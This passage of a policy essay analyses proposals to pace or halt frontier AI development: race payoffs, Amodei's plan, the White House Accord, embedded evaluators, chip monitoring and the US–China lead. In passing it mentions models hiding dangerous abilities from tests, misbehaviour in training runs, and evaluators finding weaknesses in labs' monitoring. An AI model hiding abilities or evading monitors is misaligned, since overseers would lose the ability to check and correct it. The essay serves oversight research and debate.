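| Race | Stop | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | Race | 0 | 0 |

If winning is a prize, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

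If winning is dangerous even for the winner, A prefers to stop as long as B stops too. Its only reason to race is the fear that B will. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop too.

In the dangerous case, an inspector who could show each company that the other had stopped would solve the problem without penalties. In the prize case, A would race even if it were certain that B had stopped, so inspection would also need a penalty. If the fine for cheating were worth 4 points, inspectors would have to catch cheats more than a quarter of the time.

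B could also punish A by starting to race again. If the payoffs are monthly and B notices after a month, A gains 1 point in the first month and loses 2 in every month after that. Fast detection might be enough to deter A, unless a month's head start could win the race for good, as it might in a runaway.

Vinge's argument that bans fail assumes that developers see advanced AI as a prize for whoever builds it first. Anthropic's policy of delaying if every close rival is equally careful fits better if developers see it as a danger to everyone, but a company can easily talk as if AI were a danger and act as if it were a prize. A single company that sees a prize is also enough to spoil an agreement, because the others know it will race. To hold, a rule therefore needs inspectors to check what companies are doing and penalties to deter them from racing.

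### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei set out a three-step plan, though the steps need not come strictly in order. In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

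The second step could use checkpoints. In an example from *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the plan by the law firm Holland & Knight, a company would need specified alignment certificates before further developing a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate.

The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes how Amodei divides the third step into levels of difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, are harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is harder still. The hardest is an agreement to limit the overall rate of progress, or to pause. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent, though missiles are much easier to count than software improvements.

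American companies that tried the second step by themselves might break the law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some agreements, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the justification. Holland & Knight warns that a court could classify a pacing agreement this way, in which case a good safety reason would be unlikely to save it. Companies would be safer if they paid for safety research together while each chose its own timetable, but that arrangement would not include a promise to slow down.

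Amodei suggests the government could mediate or waive the antitrust rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few companies from one country would write the rules for everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that only large, established companies could afford to comply.

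These objections are strongest against a private agreement. A law that bound every frontier company would need no waiver, because competitors would not have to agree on anything. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei himself calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method. The law could also exempt small companies until they approached the frontier.

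In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that companies shouldn't set their own limits. He notes that Anthropic is ahead and was not worried enough to delay selling its shares. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

Karpf also disputes Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. The law requires their presence and backs them with large fines. Evaluators invited by a company might be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Karpf adds that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff working beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

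Karpf is right about enforcement, and the payoff table supports him, since an invited evaluator can't impose a penalty. He is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. According to thezvi, Amodei wrote in November that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### The White House Accord

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, he instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. His administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the accord's title doesn't refer to systems far beyond human ability.

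Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to. The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor models during training and use and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

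On 3 December, the White House announced dates for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for the controls, and its board committee should aim to meet to review compliance.

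A company that misses these dates breaks no law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies have no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although they promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

The Accord is not a stopping rule, because it specifies no level of ability or computing power and requires no halt. It therefore has no condition for resuming. A company could go on training even after an auditor found that its monitoring had failed. The Accord could give rivals some assurance about one another, which would help in the dangerous case, but it adds no penalty for the prize case.

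The government might still go further. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of the industry. Karpf cites its former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could do much more with its existing powers. If a company publicly promised to stop at a certain point but secretly continued, the commission might be able to treat that as deception. But it would be acting only after the promise was broken, and only against a company that had made one.

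### Other governments and international bodies

The European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model. Britain has concentrated on testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and so is badly placed to stop a training run. Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, where governments including the United States and China acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At a later summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration. The summits set no limits on AI development.

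China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", a phrase that Alberto attributes to President Xi Jinping. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global governance. These objections are to a plan that American companies and their allies would write first and offer to China later, so they do not show whether China would accept limits it had helped to write. In July 2025, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

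In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that the United States and China could agree to limit the speed of AI development, because neither country gave up anything it wanted or had to let in inspectors. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, considers the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, according to an Associated Press report republished by The Times of Israel.

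The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that dangers on the scale Amodei describes need a wider body than a group of democracies. It proposes that the United Nations General Assembly start work on verification before the next big leap in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards, and a body with broad legitimacy would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This body would still depend on the United States and China to admit its inspectors.

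### What the evaluators can see

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also learn little from these tests about how a company supervises the models it uses internally. Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill both gaps.

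METR has had this kind of access at Anthropic since October. Six of its employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

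These terms are better than the companies first wanted. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

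Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already ran a joint business group with. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's own requirements, including that evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic.

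Altman promised the same employee-like access at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi concludes that the agreements fall well short of the promise. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, but they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

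According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also chooses which employees some of the assessors may talk to and in many cases approves the members of their teams. For a stopping rule, the worst gap is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Time and staff are short even where access is good. METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic's pace took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people. METR can now hire more people because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months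 to August. It has also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems in exercises of three weeks each. Evaluators can therefore find real faults quickly when they have a narrow question and the freedom to look.

Even with better access, inspectors would have to rely on uncertain measurements. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. An inspector with that evidence could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its threshold, which was a doubling.

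Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A law could change that by giving evaluators a right of entry and requiring them to report a crossed line to an agency that could halt training. The agency would also have to choose the evaluator, because otherwise the company could replace METR with a friendlier one.

### Counting chips

Governments that don't trust each other are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their companies' code, but they might let inspectors count chips. A frontier model needs thousands of chips, few companies can make the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors could start from the manufacturers' sales records, follow each batch to a data centre and check that the chips were still there.

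Large data centres are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The 32,000 chips that could perform 10^26 operations in three months would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The 320 chips that could perform 10^24 in the same time would draw less than half a megawatt, about as much as a large supermarket. Satellite pictures and electricity records would help to find the larger group but not the smaller one.

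The number of chips, multiplied by their top speed and the time they ran, gives an upper limit on the operations they performed, but doesn't show what the operations were for. Pretraining requires the chips to exchange data constantly at high speed, so inspectors could restrict the links between groups of chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends most of the time producing attempts at tasks, which looks much like answering customers.

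Amodei supports three bills in Congress, which thezvi identifies as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to confirm where advanced chips are after export. It is meant to keep chips from China, but countries could use the same technique under a treaty to show that no country was hiding chips.

| Proposed line | Embedded evaluators | Monitoring of chips and data centres |
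|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Can check the records of each run | Can set an upper limit on the total |
| Pretraining loss | Can repeat the test on the model | Can't check |
| Dangerous abilities | Can test for them, unless the model hides them | Can't check |
| Superintelligence | Can look for warning signs, but have no agreed test | Can only make it less likely, by keeping computing power very low |
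| Waiting period | Can check which jobs used the new model, if the company keeps records | Can't tell which model is running |
| Cap on computing for AI research | Can check how the company labels its jobs | Can check the total but not its purpose |

Evaluators can check more of the proposed stopping points than chip monitoring can, but only inside companies that must let them in. Chip monitoring requires much less trust. A national law could rely mainly on evaluators, while an agreement between the United States and China would probably have to begin with chip monitoring and a limit on computing power, despite the weaknesses of such a limit.

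### Would China overtake a slower America?

The usual objection to an American law is that China would keep developing AI and take the lead. ChinaTalk concluded that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely. Chinese laboratories train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. They also copy methods that others have already shown to work, and buy training tasks a few months late, when they are much cheaper.

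Most of that estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months based on past trends. The institute then estimated, from scarce evidence such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that distillation cuts that lead in half.

Each further step in AI ability requires multiplying the computing power, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. The table is a rough calculation that assumes every doubling of the American computing advantage is worth the same number of months. The last two columns are based on different assumptions about how much Chinese laboratories would still gain by following American ones.

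| US computing power given up | Remaining US advantage | Lead without following | Lead if following recovers half | Lead if following still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that restricting computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead held back finished models for six more months, Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer to learn from them. The gap might stay the same or even widen, but capabilities inside the American companies would grow as fast as before.

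One counterargument is that Chinese laboratories make up for scarce chips with better methods. ChinaTalk doubts this, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and American companies learn from Chinese inventions too. China may also be further behind than it looks, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk thinks this makes the true American lead about two months longer than it appears.

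American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead over China should grow, which would give the United States more room to slow down. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

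An average gap can also hide a smaller gap in the ability that matters most. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in coding by AI agents, where it seems to have copied most. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. AI research is mostly software work, so China may be less than six months behind in the skill that could start a runaway. If one did start, a lead of a few months could become decisive, which strengthens the case for racing if the runaway would be a prize and for stopping if it would be dangerous.

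The China objection is weak against a modest speed limit but much stronger against a long halt by the United States alone. Lifland estimates that the waiting periods Amodei proposes would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, well within the present American lead over Chinese laboratories. During a halt of several years, Chinese laboratories could catch up with the last American models and then continue on their own. Amodei similarly rejects a pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, but thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

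### Who decides when to resume?

Experts can estimate that training a certain model carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, but their expertise doesn't settle whether new medicines are worth that risk. Whoever decides this is choosing for everyone who would bear the risk or miss the benefits, and most of those people live outside the United States and own no shares in an AI company. Gomez and the Toda Peace Institute have good reason to object to a handful of American companies making that decision.

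Wide consultation is too slow to repeat for every new model. Legislatures or treaty members could instead set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and leave an agency to judge whether a particular model exceeds it. The agency would need better measurement tools than exist today. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that regulation will be weaker without scientifically valid ways of measuring models.

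The decision to resume is at least as important as the decision to stop. OpenAI made both decisions itself in September, when every day of the pause was costing it money, which gave it a reason to resume early. A public agency might instead keep a halt in place too long, because people would blame it for a disaster but hardly ever for a cure that came a year late. A law could limit both biases by requiring the agency to publish its tests beforehand and give reasons if it refused to let a company restart after passing them.

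The law also has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a halt expires on a fixed date unless the agency renews it, development is more likely to resume. If the halt lasts until the agency lifts it, development is more likely to stay stopped. The 2025 Statement on superintelligence takes the second approach.

If an international halt could end only by unanimous consent, each member country would have a veto, and one that was behind might use it to keep its rivals from resuming. Under majority voting, the leading country might leave the agreement if it lost the vote. Governments would find it easier to agree on the conditions for resuming before a halt than during one, when each would know whether it stood to gain from starting again.
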